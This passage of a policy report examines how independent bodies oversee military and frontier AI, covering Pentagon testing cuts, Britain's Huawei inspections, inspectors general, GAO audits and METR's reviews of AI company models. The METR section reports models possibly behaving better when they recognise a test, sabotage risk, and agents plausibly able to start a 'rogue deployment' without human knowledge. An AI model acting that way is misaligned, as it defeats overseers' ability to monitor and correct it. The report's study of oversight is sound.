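The Defense Department already has an office meant to resist that conflict of interest. Congress created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to oversee the testing of major weapons and report to lawmakers each year. Operational testing means trying a system in realistic conditions with the kind of people who will use it. It may reveal, for example, that soldiers wearing gloves cannot press the buttons on a radio that meets its specification. For Example A, real analysts would use the model under time pressure, with schools and hospitals hidden among the possible targets. The test would measure how many of these the analysts caught.

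In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, citing an internal study (Breaking Defense, 2025). He wanted to remove functions that the law did not require or that duplicated work elsewhere. According to the Project On Government Oversight's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, this reduced the staff by more than half, and Hegseth also ended the office's authority to hire contractors, who had supplied expertise that its staff lacked. Much of that expertise came from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a Pentagon-funded research organization. The institute's president told staff in a letter that the department had terminated all their tasks for the office, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank*.

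A year later, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by congressional auditors at GAO, found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. GAO expected the office to struggle to oversee testing effectively if this continued. The review covers weapons in general, but oversight of AI seems likely to suffer at least as much, because AI is a new specialty and suppliers can replace a model several times in the years it takes to test a ship.

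The office might not have covered Example A even at full strength. The law requires it to cover programs above certain cost thresholds and others that officials choose to designate. A command could license a commercial model for far less than those thresholds, and the model could still influence hundreds of strikes.

### Britain's inspection of Huawei

Britain has the longest public record of cleared inspectors examining a company's secret technology. British operators, especially BT, had built Huawei equipment into their networks, and officials feared that China might use it to spy on Britain or shut down its communications. In 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where staff with the highest level of British clearance searched Huawei's source code and equipment for weaknesses. Huawei paid them, and the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation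 Centre Oversight Board Annual Report* (2021) states that the centre belonged to a company whose indirect parent was Huawei.

In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee criticized the arrangement as self-policing. A government review nevertheless kept the inspectors on Huawei's payroll, largely because employees could see everything, including parts from other suppliers who had signed confidentiality agreements with Huawei. The government instead changed who judged the inspectors' work. From 2014 an oversight board under a senior official from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, reported to the National Security Adviser every year and published a version of its report. Huawei, government departments and telecoms operators all had seats on the board.

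The HCSEC Oversight Board's early verdicts were favorable. Its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) concluded that the centre had provided assurance that any risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". Two years later, the board's report for 2017-18 attributed new risks to shortcomings in Huawei's engineering and offered "only limited assurance". The Register's *UK's Huawei handler dials back support for Chinese giant's kit* (2018) described the implications for BT, which used Huawei equipment throughout the backbone of its network.

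The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2018 Annual Report*, published in 2019, is unusually specific for a document about national security. Inspectors found 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in the software for a mobile base station. The copies came from four different versions, and some were old enough to contain publicly known flaws. An engineer who fixed one copy could easily miss the others. The board described poor workmanship, and Li and Soo reported in the South China Morning Post that the British authorities did not think the Chinese state was behind the defects. The finding was awkward both for Huawei's critics, who had warned of deliberate back doors, and for Huawei, which had insisted that its products were safe.

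The inspectors also struggled to show that they were reading the right code. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler turns it into the binary file that runs on the equipment. The centre inspected the source, but operators installed binaries supplied by Huawei. To check that those binaries came from the source they had inspected, the inspectors tried to compile it themselves and compare the result with Huawei's file. But Huawei's build process was so untidy that the same source could produce different binaries, so a mismatch did not prove that the inspectors had the wrong source. More than eight years after the centre opened, the board warned that, until Huawei fixed this, nobody could be confident that the code under inspection was the code running in British networks.

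AI models avoid part of this problem because the weights are the same file in the laboratory and in use, and a tester can confirm this by comparing short digital fingerprints of the two copies. The problem remains for the rest of the system. In Example A, the command might change the instructions that accompany each request, or connect a new source of intelligence reports, without changing the fingerprint of the weights.

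The centre's competence improved in 2019, according to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*, and the accounting firm Ernst & Young found no major concern about its independence from Huawei's headquarters. But the centre's findings about Huawei got worse. Converge Digest reported that the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2020 Annual Report* (2020) described a flaw of "national significance" in equipment already in use. Huawei had promised to overhaul its engineering, but the board had seen nothing to make it confident that the overhaul would succeed, and it still gave only limited assurance.

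The inspections probably influenced British policy less than this record suggests. In July 2020 the government ordered operators to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Its stated reason was that new US sanctions would force Huawei to replace many of its chips, and that Britain could no longer be confident of managing the risk. Ministers had learned of the defects from the 2018 and 2019 reports but had not imposed a ban. The reports had, however, identified hundreds of specific faults for operators to deal with.

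### Who the testers depend on

Few people understand both large language models and, say, nuclear weapons design, and AI companies can usually pay them more than a government can. TRAINS is a sensible response, since an agency can lend an expert for a week instead of hiring one. But lending does not create more experts, and a small office remains vulnerable to the loss of a few people. CAISI lost two directors within months in 2026. According to Khanna's letter, the administration ousted the first, Collin Burns, after four days in April, and many people attributed this to hostility toward his former employer, Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July.

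A cleared tester can also keep working only as long as the government allows it. Officials can suspend or revoke a clearance, and US courts have mostly declined to second-guess such decisions since the Supreme Court's 1988 ruling in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*. In April 2025 President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the government's civilian cybersecurity agency who had rejected claims of fraud in the 2020 election. He also suspended clearances held by people at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs worked. A firm testing the model in Example A would have this in mind before criticizing the command. Defenders of clearances can fairly reply that a government must be able to remove people it no longer trusts with secrets. An independent appeal would make abuse harder, but the government would still have the final say over its secrets.

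The risk that inspectors will come to serve the interests of the companies they inspect, known as capture, depends on more than who pays them. Huawei paid the Banbury inspectors, and they still documented hundreds of faults in its products. They answered to a board chaired by a government official, and their careers depended on British security clearances as well as Huawei's money. British officials may also have found it easier to be strict with a Chinese company than with a domestic one. The NSA takes no money from AI developers but wants their products. It already uses Anthropic's Mythos model experimentally to probe networks, and part of the agency temporarily lost access during a dispute over export controls. Its testers might hesitate to call a model too dangerous if their colleagues were waiting to use it.

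The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a related objection: the NSA's director both sets the threshold for covered models and decides which ones meet it, so no outside expert can catch an error. It proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centers, which have cleared staff and secure rooms and take no money from the developers. This would probably help, but the centers depend on the government for funding. One center it names belongs to the Institute for Defense Analyses, which lost all its work for the Pentagon's test office when Hegseth cut that office. Such a center could judge a company's model in Example B with some independence, but it would have less in Example A, where it would be judging its own customer.

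Secrecy also prevents outsiders from noticing when a test was poor. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that a hidden framework leaves the public ignorant of the criteria, the companies involved and the reasoning behind each result. Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret, since publishing them would help attackers and ruin the test. Their case for keeping the results secret is much weaker. The British AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names the models, describes the simulated company network that the testers attacked and states that the safeguards were off. The Huawei board reported in a similar way for years, even though its files contained classified material.

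American officials could publish a short verdict on each model without revealing any of the test questions. But developers take part voluntarily, so a company that expected a bad verdict could decline the test. Huawei had less choice, because it needed the British government's tolerance to keep selling to British operators.

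## Inspectors general and other government watchdogs

Companies can refuse CAISI's tests, but the command in Example A cannot turn away an inspector general. An inspector general is a watchdog inside a government body who has legal powers to see its records and who reports to both its head and the legislature. Most US inspectors general get their powers from a 1978 law aimed mainly at fraud and waste, and they still spend much of their time on financial matters. The Defense Department's Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG) has nevertheless reviewed the department's AI several times since 2019, including programs that outsiders know almost nothing about.

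### Powers and procedure

The president appoints the inspectors general of the large departments, and the Senate confirms them. The Inspector General Act, as posted by HUD OIG (the housing department's watchdog), lists the skills that qualify a candidate: accounting, auditing, financial analysis, law, management analysis, public administration and investigations. Computing is not on the list, although an inspector general can hire people who understand it. The U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* bars members of the armed forces, active or reserve, from serving as the Pentagon's inspector general.

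An inspector general's main advantage is access. DoW OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026), a memorandum from the Pentagon watchdog under its newer name, reminds officials that the law entitles its staff to access the people and materials they consider necessary. In Example A, a cleared tester would see the strike records only if the command agreed that the tester needed them, whereas an inspector general would largely make that decision.

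The Pentagon's inspector general can also subpoena the supplier, which means legally ordering it to hand over documents or its engineers to testify. The inspector general must give the attorney general seven days' notice before ordering testimony, and a federal court can enforce the order. Hardly any other auditor of Example A could compel both the supplier and the military to answer.

Federal employees are an odd exception, because the inspector general cannot subpoena their testimony and usually has to rely on their superiors to make them cooperate. This works less well when the witness is the head of the department. When DoD OIG investigated Hegseth's use of Signal, a commercial messaging app, to discuss an imminent strike in Yemen, he declined an interview and sent a written statement.

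A review usually begins with a memorandum like the one above, which states the objective and gives the offices concerned five days to name two contacts, one who knows the subject and one senior enough to deal with the watchdog's leaders. The reviewers collect documents and interview officials, and they may change the objective along the way. They send a draft to the responsible managers, print the managers' comments in the final report, and keep checking until the managers prove they did what they promised.

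The last stage can take years because an inspector general can only recommend changes. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyzes satellite and drone imagery for the military. The *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) from its Office of Inspector General (NGA OIG) lists 11 older recommendations that the agency had not carried out by the end of March 2026. One dates from July 2022 and concerns the lessons of the Covid-19 pandemic.

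Watchdogs put pressure on agencies through publicity and through Congress. Every inspector general reports to Congress twice a year and can also write an urgent report on a serious problem, which the head of the agency must send to Congress within seven days. When the subject is secret, there is little publicity, so the pressure has to come from Congress.

### How a secretary can stop an inquiry

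A department head generally may not prevent the department's inspector general from starting or finishing an audit, but Congress made an exception for the Pentagon. Its inspector general works under the defense secretary's "authority, direction, and control" on audits that need information about sensitive operational plans, intelligence, counterintelligence, certain criminal investigations or anything else whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. The secretary may prohibit such an audit, cut off access to the information or block a subpoena after deciding that national security requires it.

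Example A involves at least two of those categories, since the model processes intercepted calls and its output feeds into strike plans. The exception therefore covers the military AI that most needs an independent audit, but probably not the department's payroll software.

The law requires the inspector general to notify several congressional committees within 30 days of the secretary using this power, and the secretary must send them reasons within another 30. Congress could therefore wait two months to learn why an audit of the targeting model had stopped, and the public might never hear of it. The notice requirement also covers only formal orders, so it does not apply when a secretary informally lets it be known that an inquiry would be unwelcome.

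A separate statute similarly lets the CIA director halt the work of the agency's inspector general to protect "vital national security interests". The director must explain the decision to the congressional intelligence committees within seven days, a much shorter deadline than the Pentagon's.

These powers have a reasonable purpose. Showing an auditor the target list just before an operation adds one more person who could leak it, and delaying the audit by a few weeks might do no harm. But the law does not limit the secretary to delaying an audit, and the secretary alone decides when using these powers is necessary.

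### The January 2025 dismissals

A president can also replace the watchdog. On January 24, 2025, in the first week of his second term, President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal judge declines to reinstate eight inspectors general fired by Trump*. They included Robert Storch at the Defense Department. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, they learned of it from a two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", and their agencies then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings.

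A president may legally remove an inspector general only after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a substantive reason specific to the case. Trump gave neither. Storch and seven others sued in February 2025, asking the court to declare that they still held their posts.

On September 24, 2025, Judge Ana Reyes found that Trump had violated the act but refused to reinstate the fired inspectors general, as Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) reported. She reasoned that losing 30 days of work was not an irreparable harm, because the president could have reinstated them, sent the required notice and removed them again a month later. She put off deciding whether they were entitled to other remedies until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the president's power to dismiss members of independent agencies. The Civil Rights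 Litigation Clearinghouse still lists the inspectors general's case as ongoing.

The ruling makes the statutory protection look weak. A president who follows the law can still dismiss an inspector general by sending a letter and waiting a month, and if a president ignores the law, a court may not order the dismissal undone. An inspector general considering an audit of Example A would know this, much as a cleared tester knows that officials can withdraw a clearance.

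The office kept working after the dismissals. DoD OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), which covers April to September 2025, is signed by an acting inspector general. In December 2025 the office published its finding that Hegseth had sent sensitive, nonpublic operational information over Signal, some of it from an email marked Secret. Hegseth replied that he had the authority to decide what was classified and had judged that these details did not need to be. The report was plainly unwelcome to the secretary, who still had legal control over any audit touching on operational plans. One report cannot show how many inquiries the office avoided, but it is good evidence that the dismissals had not silenced the office.

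### The inspector general's record on AI

The earliest of these AI reviews, DoD OIG's *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data* (2020), examined how four parts of the department and two contractors protected the data behind their AI projects. These organizations had not consistently enforced strong passwords, locked idle systems, watched their networks for unusual activity or scanned them for viruses. The auditors also found that the department needed a standard definition of AI, a guide to which AI data to classify, and a reliable way to count its AI projects.

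Outsiders can also read how the managers responded. The Army, Marine Corps and Air Force agreed to fix the weaknesses. The Navy disputed a finding on physical security and did not answer the recommendations, and the director of the department's Strategic Capabilities Office accepted only some of them. All this is useful, but the auditors checked whether the data could be stolen and whether anyone was in charge, not whether any of the AI worked.

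According to Inside Defense, the Defense Department's Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG) announced a review of the National Security Agency's use of AI in August 2020, terminated it in July 2021, and revived it the next month as a joint project with the agency's own inspector general. DoD OIG's *Announcement of the Joint Evaluation of the National Security Agency Integration of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) went to the director of national intelligence, among others. The reviewers set out to assess how the agency was building AI into signals intelligence (the collection and analysis of intercepted communications) and whether it followed official guidance.

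DoD OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Security Agency's Integration of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) appeared that October, 26 months after the first announcement. In its public entry, the office states that the report is classified, invites requests under the Freedom of Information Act, and mentions a copy in its reading room for released records, but gives no findings. Readers of the announcements alone would know that two watchdogs had examined the subject and on what terms, but not whether they had concerns.

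The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads the Pentagon's AI policy and supplies some of its AI tools. In a public review, DoD OIG (2024) set out to assess both activities. It found the policy work so far behind that it dropped its assessment of how the office supplies tools, and said it would consider a later evaluation of how the office buys and develops AI.

The remaining study was about missing documents. The deputy secretary had ordered a directive defining the AI office's responsibilities by June 1, 2022, but it was still a draft two years later. Officials blamed the effort of consulting the whole department and a shortage of staff to publish policies. The reviewers concluded that other parts of the department did not clearly know what the office was responsible for.

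The AI office neither agreed nor disagreed with the two recommendations. It produced one overdue plan, so the watchdog closed that recommendation. The office said it was working on the rest, so the watchdog marked the other recommendation "resolved", meaning that managers have agreed to act or proposed a suitable fix. A resolved recommendation can remain unfinished for years, which is easy to miss in a summary table.

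The review closest to Example A concerned Maven, the program that detects and tracks objects in drone and satellite imagery. DefenseScoop's *Watchdogs move to evaluate NGA's Maven integration* reported that the Pentagon's inspector general had started the review on its own initiative, jointly with the inspector general of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA). They issued a classified report on February 10, 2026, and DoD OIG (2026) noted the next day that no redacted version was available. The government's website for such reports lists one open recommendation from DoW OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven*, but its public text reads only "Report is Classified."

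NGA OIG, the other partner in the review, published a short unclassified summary in its semiannual report. The reviewers found that the agency had made "significant progress" in bringing Maven into its work and supplying it to military commands, in line with department policy. But the agency had no formal process for deciding which Maven capabilities to build, standardize and maintain, and the reviewers recommended creating one. This is presumably the recommendation that the Pentagon's listing withholds. The NGA summary suggests that the Pentagon's office could have published one too, and that outsiders should check what every watchdog in a joint review publishes.

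Even a full copy might not answer the main questions about Example A. The review was meant to assess how effectively the agency had integrated Maven and supplied it to others, and the summary does not mention how often the software mistook one object for another or what happened when it did. The agency controls only the part of Maven that deals with imagery, while the CDAO took over the rest. The language model that ranks the targets in Example A would be a different system, probably beyond the scope of such a review.

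NGA's watchdog opened two more inquiries in March 2026, both of them alerts. One concerns the agency's "support to the targeting enterprise" and the other its support to combatant commands, which run US military operations around the world. The watchdog classified the background and objective of both. The titles show that it saw something in the agency's targeting work that deserved management's attention, but they don't show whether AI was involved.

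On June 29, 2026, the Pentagon's office announced the follow-up review mentioned above, which would determine what had happened to AI recommendations still open from five earlier reports. Two of the reports are advisories on quantum technology. Two others, the Maven report and a 2023 evaluation of how the defense intelligence agencies use language technology such as automatic translation, are classified. The fifth is the 2024 review of the AI office. Its inclusion implies that at least one of its recommendations was still open. GAO cites the overdue directive as published, so the missing piece may be the more detailed instruction meant to accompany it.

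The memorandum announces work and contains no findings, but it shows that somebody is checking whether officials kept their promises, including those the public cannot read. A good follow-up would be especially valuable for the classified reports because reporters cannot track those recommendations themselves.

None of the unclassified findings from these reviews includes an error rate for an AI system. The reviewers asked whether the department had policies, plans and passwords. Those questions suit offices staffed by auditors, and they are sensible ones, because an organization that cannot say who is responsible for its AI is unlikely to be checking it well. The way the offices measure their own success may also help explain the lack of error rates. DoD OIG told Congress that it had returned $8 to the government for every $1 it spent in the year to September 2025. The public entry for the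 Maven report records $0 in questioned costs and $0 in funds that the department could put to better use, and those amounts would be the same if the review had prevented a strike on a school.

### What GAO found in October 2026

GAO works for Congress, so the defense secretary cannot direct its audits. It can sue an agency that withholds records, unless the records concern activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. GAO might therefore have to depend on the agency's cooperation to get the intercepted calls in Example A.

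In October 2026 GAO reported on Responsible AI, the Pentagon's approach to keeping AI systems safe and trustworthy. The department had set itself 64 tasks in 2022, from building tools to training staff. By April 2026, 29 were unfinished, according to *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the news site Bot Mutiny's account of the findings. The council that coordinates the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials said they had been busy with other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. The council still has no charter, and GAO warned that it could become inactive again.

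*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the office responsible for the program had filled only three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026. One of the ten was for an AI ethicist. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganization that had moved the CDAO down a level. The CDAO reported to the deputy secretary until August 2025 and now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, who led the negotiations with Anthropic.

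GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI system each. The ten included the military services, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and two intelligence agencies, and their systems included automatic target recognition and AI agents. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that nine had established an oversight body in their guidance or begun to, and seven had taken steps toward oversight activities. Seven said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know. Four had not identified any operational risks. Four said no requirement for their system matched the department's principles for Responsible AI.

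The three who did not know about monitoring are the most worrying, because monitoring after deployment is how anyone would discover that analysts were approving bad targets. Some of the ten systems may have been early projects whose managers had not yet decided. GAO cautions that ten cases cannot represent the whole department. The answers also came from the offices running the systems, so they may well be too favorable.

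Two complaints from the survey closely match Example A. The Marine Corps said the department's Responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks. The Air Force said it could not learn enough about the data, algorithms or characteristics of suppliers' proprietary models. A command running a supplier's model on a secret network would have both problems. It could not look inside the model or use the department's tools to check it from outside.

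GAO collected those answers between June and August 2025 and published them 14 months later. By then the department had broken with Anthropic and signed agreements with eight other companies. GAO updated its case summaries through March 2026, before the new companies' models began to arrive on classified networks. Findings about management, such as a missing charter, can still hold after such a delay, but a finding about a particular model's accuracy could be out of date before it is published.

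In an email, the department accepted both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staff shortage. GAO also suggested that Congress order the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI staffing and collaboration, which remained open in May 2026. Auditors usually take this step when they can't persuade an agency to act. Persuasion does sometimes work. For example, GAO had asked for a more comprehensive AI strategy and later judged that the department's 2023 strategy met the intent of its recommendation.

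The department's buyers could also help future auditors by recording what goes wrong. In a separate review of AI purchasing, GAO found that the agencies it reviewed, including the Defense Department, were not yet systematically collecting lessons from their purchases. Without those records, a command might sign a contract that gives it no right to see the supplier's test results, even if another command had already discovered that problem in the same contract.

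### Counting the systems

The Pentagon's watchdog recommended a central repository of AI projects in 2020, but the inventory GAO reviewed two years later left out classified work. According to EconoTimes, the department had counted 378 "use cases" by February 2026, but officials told GAO they were still seeking information and that the true total was probably higher.

The number also doesn't reflect differences in scale. GAO defines a use case as a specific scenario in which someone uses AI. A tool that summarizes meetings for one office would count as one, and so might the targeting model in Example A, even if it ranked thousands of buildings a month. A more useful inventory would record what each system can affect, who supplied it, when the supplier last replaced the model and who is responsible for monitoring it. An inspector general could then select the most dangerous systems rather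 than rely on the ones officials mention.

Civilian agencies must publish inventories of their AI once a year, and for 2024 they disclosed more than 1,700 uses. The White House budget office's rules exempt the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, so the public sees no list of their uses. There is a good case for hiding many of the entries, since a list of what the military automates would help an enemy work out what the military can detect. But the exemption covers the whole department, including software that schedules truck repairs. The department could publish its harmless entries and a total for the rest, broken down by broad purpose, without revealing much.

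### Watchdogs abroad

Some foreign watchdogs have published more about the use of algorithms in security work. Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) can examine national security work in any part of the government and see almost any record except cabinet secrets. One of its published reviews examined how the Canada Border Services Agency compares air passengers' data with prepared "scenarios" to decide whom to examine more closely. NSIRA found that the border agency had not consistently justified its indicators, which created a risk of discrimination. It also found that poor records made it hard to verify whether individual decisions were lawful.

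The scenarios were rules written by people, so the system was simpler than a language model. But NSIRA examined why the system singled out particular people and whether those reasons were sound, which the American reports did not do. It published its findings with sensitive details removed. Its recommendations, like those of a US inspector general, are not binding. NSIRA has since opened a wider review of how Canada's security agencies use and govern AI.

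The Dutch review committee for the intelligence services (CTIVD) can work directly in the services' own computer systems, so it does not have to wait for officials to select records. In 2022 it published a report on commercial tools that automatically search the internet and other sources, including leaked personal data. It found that the law did not provide a clear enough basis for tools that intrude so far into people's privacy. Since July 2024 a temporary law on investigations of countries with offensive cyber programs has also allowed the committee to order the services to stop certain operations, a power that US inspectors general do not have. The services can appeal these orders to a court.

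At Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), judicial commissioners must approve the most intrusive surveillance warrants before they take effect, and inspectors later check how the agencies used them. In 2019 the commissioner found that MI5, the domestic security service, had handled some intercepted data unlawfully, and he subjected its later warrant applications to closer scrutiny. The case concerned data storage and deletion, not AI, but an agency that needs IPCO's approval for future warrants has a strong reason to fix the problems IPCO finds.

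These bodies would cover only part of Example A. They oversee surveillance and intelligence, so a European counterpart might examine how the command obtained its intercepted calls and whether it could lawfully feed them to a model. Their remit mostly excludes military questions, such as whether an officer should have trusted the ranked list before ordering a strike.

The nearest American equivalent is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews counterterrorism programs and had begun to look at AI. It has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving one. Two of the three sued, and a district judge ruled for them in May, but an appeals court suspended the ruling in July. Without a quorum the board cannot formally open new investigations or adopt reports. Even a full board could examine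 Example A only if the strikes were part of a counterterrorism campaign.

### An inspector general in Example A

Suppose the Pentagon's inspector general audits the targeting model, perhaps after an analyst complains. A team with clearances goes to the command and asks for six months of the model's ranked lists, the records of what officers approved, and the command's list of protected sites such as hospitals and schools. The team counts how often a protected site appeared among the top ten suggestions and how many of those the analysts removed. It also uses the time stamps to work out how long the analysts spent on each list.

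No outside tester could do this, because the evidence is in the logs of real operations. The team would also interview analysts individually, without their commander present. Some might admit that they stopped checking the justifications after the first month because the model was usually right. The team could also check the command's records on civilian harm to learn whether it investigated reports of civilian deaths. The office already knows this subject, having published an evaluation in May 2026 of how well the department had carried out its plan for reducing such harm (DoW OIG, 2026).

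The model itself would be harder to audit. The team could subpoena the supplier's test results and question its engineers about known weaknesses, but auditors trained in accounting or law might not know which results to ask for. They could borrow specialists from a national laboratory or from CAISI. Without them, the report would probably focus on procedures, as the earlier AI reviews did.

The final report would go to the secretary and the relevant committees of Congress. It might recommend that an analyst spend at least two minutes on each suggestion and that the command test every new version of the model before using it. If the command agreed, the watchdog would mark both recommendations "resolved". If the work took as long as the National Security Agency review, the recommendation to test new versions would still be useful, but the measured error rate would be for a version no longer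 in use.

The public might see only a report's title and the number of recommendations. A summary could disclose more without helping an enemy, for example that auditors had examined how analysts review AI-suggested targets, found that they often spent too little time on it, and received a promise of change by a certain date. NGA's watchdog published about that much detail on Maven.

An inspector general can do far less in Example B. The Commerce Department's inspector general could examine whether CAISI had tested the unreleased model properly, and could subpoena the company's records for that purpose. But the office oversees the department and has no general authority to audit a private company's models. If CAISI had never tested the model, the office would have little reason to be involved, and an auditor would need the company's permission to get access.

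## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

In Example B, that permission is a contract. The company decides whom to admit, and the two sides negotiate what the outsiders may examine and what they may say about it. AI companies have signed such contracts for years, mostly for short tests of models they were about to release. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with nearly the same access as its staff. OpenAI's first agreements give evaluators much less access than that, though more than they used to get.

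### From the contract to the published report

Suppose the company in Example B invites a nonprofit to examine its unreleased model, and the nonprofit proposes a team of five. The company checks each person for security risks and conflicts of interest and may reject anyone on the team. Those it accepts sign confidentiality agreements and work in the company's offices, on laptops the company owns and can monitor. They can read files there but cannot take them home.

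The company may not want all five evaluators to see everything. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some material to only part of the team, on site and under a stricter agreement. One evaluator might read how the company trained the model and tell the other four only whether the method rewards the model for hiding mistakes. For material too sensitive to share directly, an AI system could write a summary for the evaluators, who would then have to trust that system as well.

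The team tests the model, reads documents, interviews engineers and sends the company a draft. The company corrects factual errors and marks passages it wants removed because they would help a competitor or an attacker. The two sides argue over the doubtful cases, and the nonprofit publishes the rest. Brundage and colleagues want the company's board and executives to receive the full version.

The company can influence the result at every step, so the audit's independence depends largely on four terms of the contract. If the contract covers only one model, the evaluators may never learn about others. If the company pays the evaluators, they have a reason to please it. If the company can veto publication, a favorable report means less, because the company could have blocked an unfavorable one. And if the evaluators are not allowed to disclose what the company withheld, readers cannot tell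 whether a weak argument is due to weak evidence or a redaction.

### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much an auditor has verified and how much it has taken on trust. The proposal was meant partly to stop people from concluding more from an audit than it supports.

They describe Level 1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as the minimum for all developers near the state of the art. At this level, the auditor's conclusions are mostly limited to one system. In Example B, the auditor could conclude that the model it received can break into certain kinds of network, assuming the company handed over the right model and described it honestly.

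Level 2 is their near-term goal for the most advanced companies. At this level, the auditor sees more nonpublic information, relies less on the company's statements, and examines risks across the whole organization. The auditor could read the record of who approved staff use of the model, ask those people about it, and judge whether the company had followed its own rules.

At the two highest levels, the auditor assumes even less. A Level 4 auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, such as a second, stronger model in Example B that nobody had mentioned. Brundage and colleagues judge that neither Level 3 nor Level 4 is technically or organizationally feasible yet. To rule out a hidden model, an auditor would probably have to account for all the company's computing hardware and know what each machine had been doing, without giving thieves a new way to reach the weights. Secure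 enclaves, which Anthropic has helped test, might solve part of this problem. The proposal calls for funding to develop such methods and for early trials at the leading companies.

The levels would be most useful as labels on published reports. A customer who saw "Level 1" would know that the auditor had not looked for undisclosed models. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true, since a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. An audit of the model in Example B might expire as soon as the company retrained it.

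Several of the proposal's co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which carry out this kind of assessment, so they stand to gain from more of it. But they also know best what companies have refused to show them.

### METR's reviews, 2025 to 2026

METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, has tested models in partnership with developers since March 2023. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no compensation for this work, although companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. The terms of these engagements have varied a great deal.

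METR reviewed a pilot report in October 2025 in which Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning actions of their own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the report with and without redactions, along with other nonpublic evidence: internal documents, written answers to METR's questions, and interviews with key employees (METR, 2025). One of the documents was a draft critique of the report by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, so METR could compare the company's argument with the views of the company's own specialists.

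Anthropic wrote a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and answered more than two dozen questions about it. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, but it found several of the supporting claims weak. Anthropic's tests for bad behavior might have been too lenient, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual. METR also found some minor misbehavior that the tests had missed. It was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. An evaluator in Example B would not have that evidence, because the public has never used the model in that example.

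METR reviewed both the original version of that report and a later one, published both reviews, and listed the differences between them. METR (2026) did the same in May for a review of Anthropic's analysis of automated research. This is useful because a company could otherwise correct its report after reading the criticism, and the critic would appear to have made a mistake. In its full review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) also assessed the redactions, including how much Anthropic had removed from the public version and whether its reasons were convincing.

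For METR's broadest exercise, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models between February 16 and March 16, 2026. This included access to the raw text in which the models reason before they answer. The companies also shared information about how their staff used and monitored AI. A model like the one in Example B would have been within the exercise's scope.

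METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR did not think the agents could have made one highly robust against the companies' defenses.

No company could veto the report, but each could decide what nonpublic information about itself METR disclosed. Any company could withdraw silently before approving that information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and then left. METR admitted that its need for good working relationships had influenced its decisions. It contested relatively few redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its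 main conclusions. METR stands by those conclusions, and its candor about these decisions makes them more credible. Its account also shows that even an unpaid evaluator can feel pressure to be tactful.

The terms were stricter in June, when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's text. METR had an informal understanding that these staff would look only for confidential information, and it did not change its conclusions in response to their review (METR 2026). But it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight", because OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on nonpublic information.

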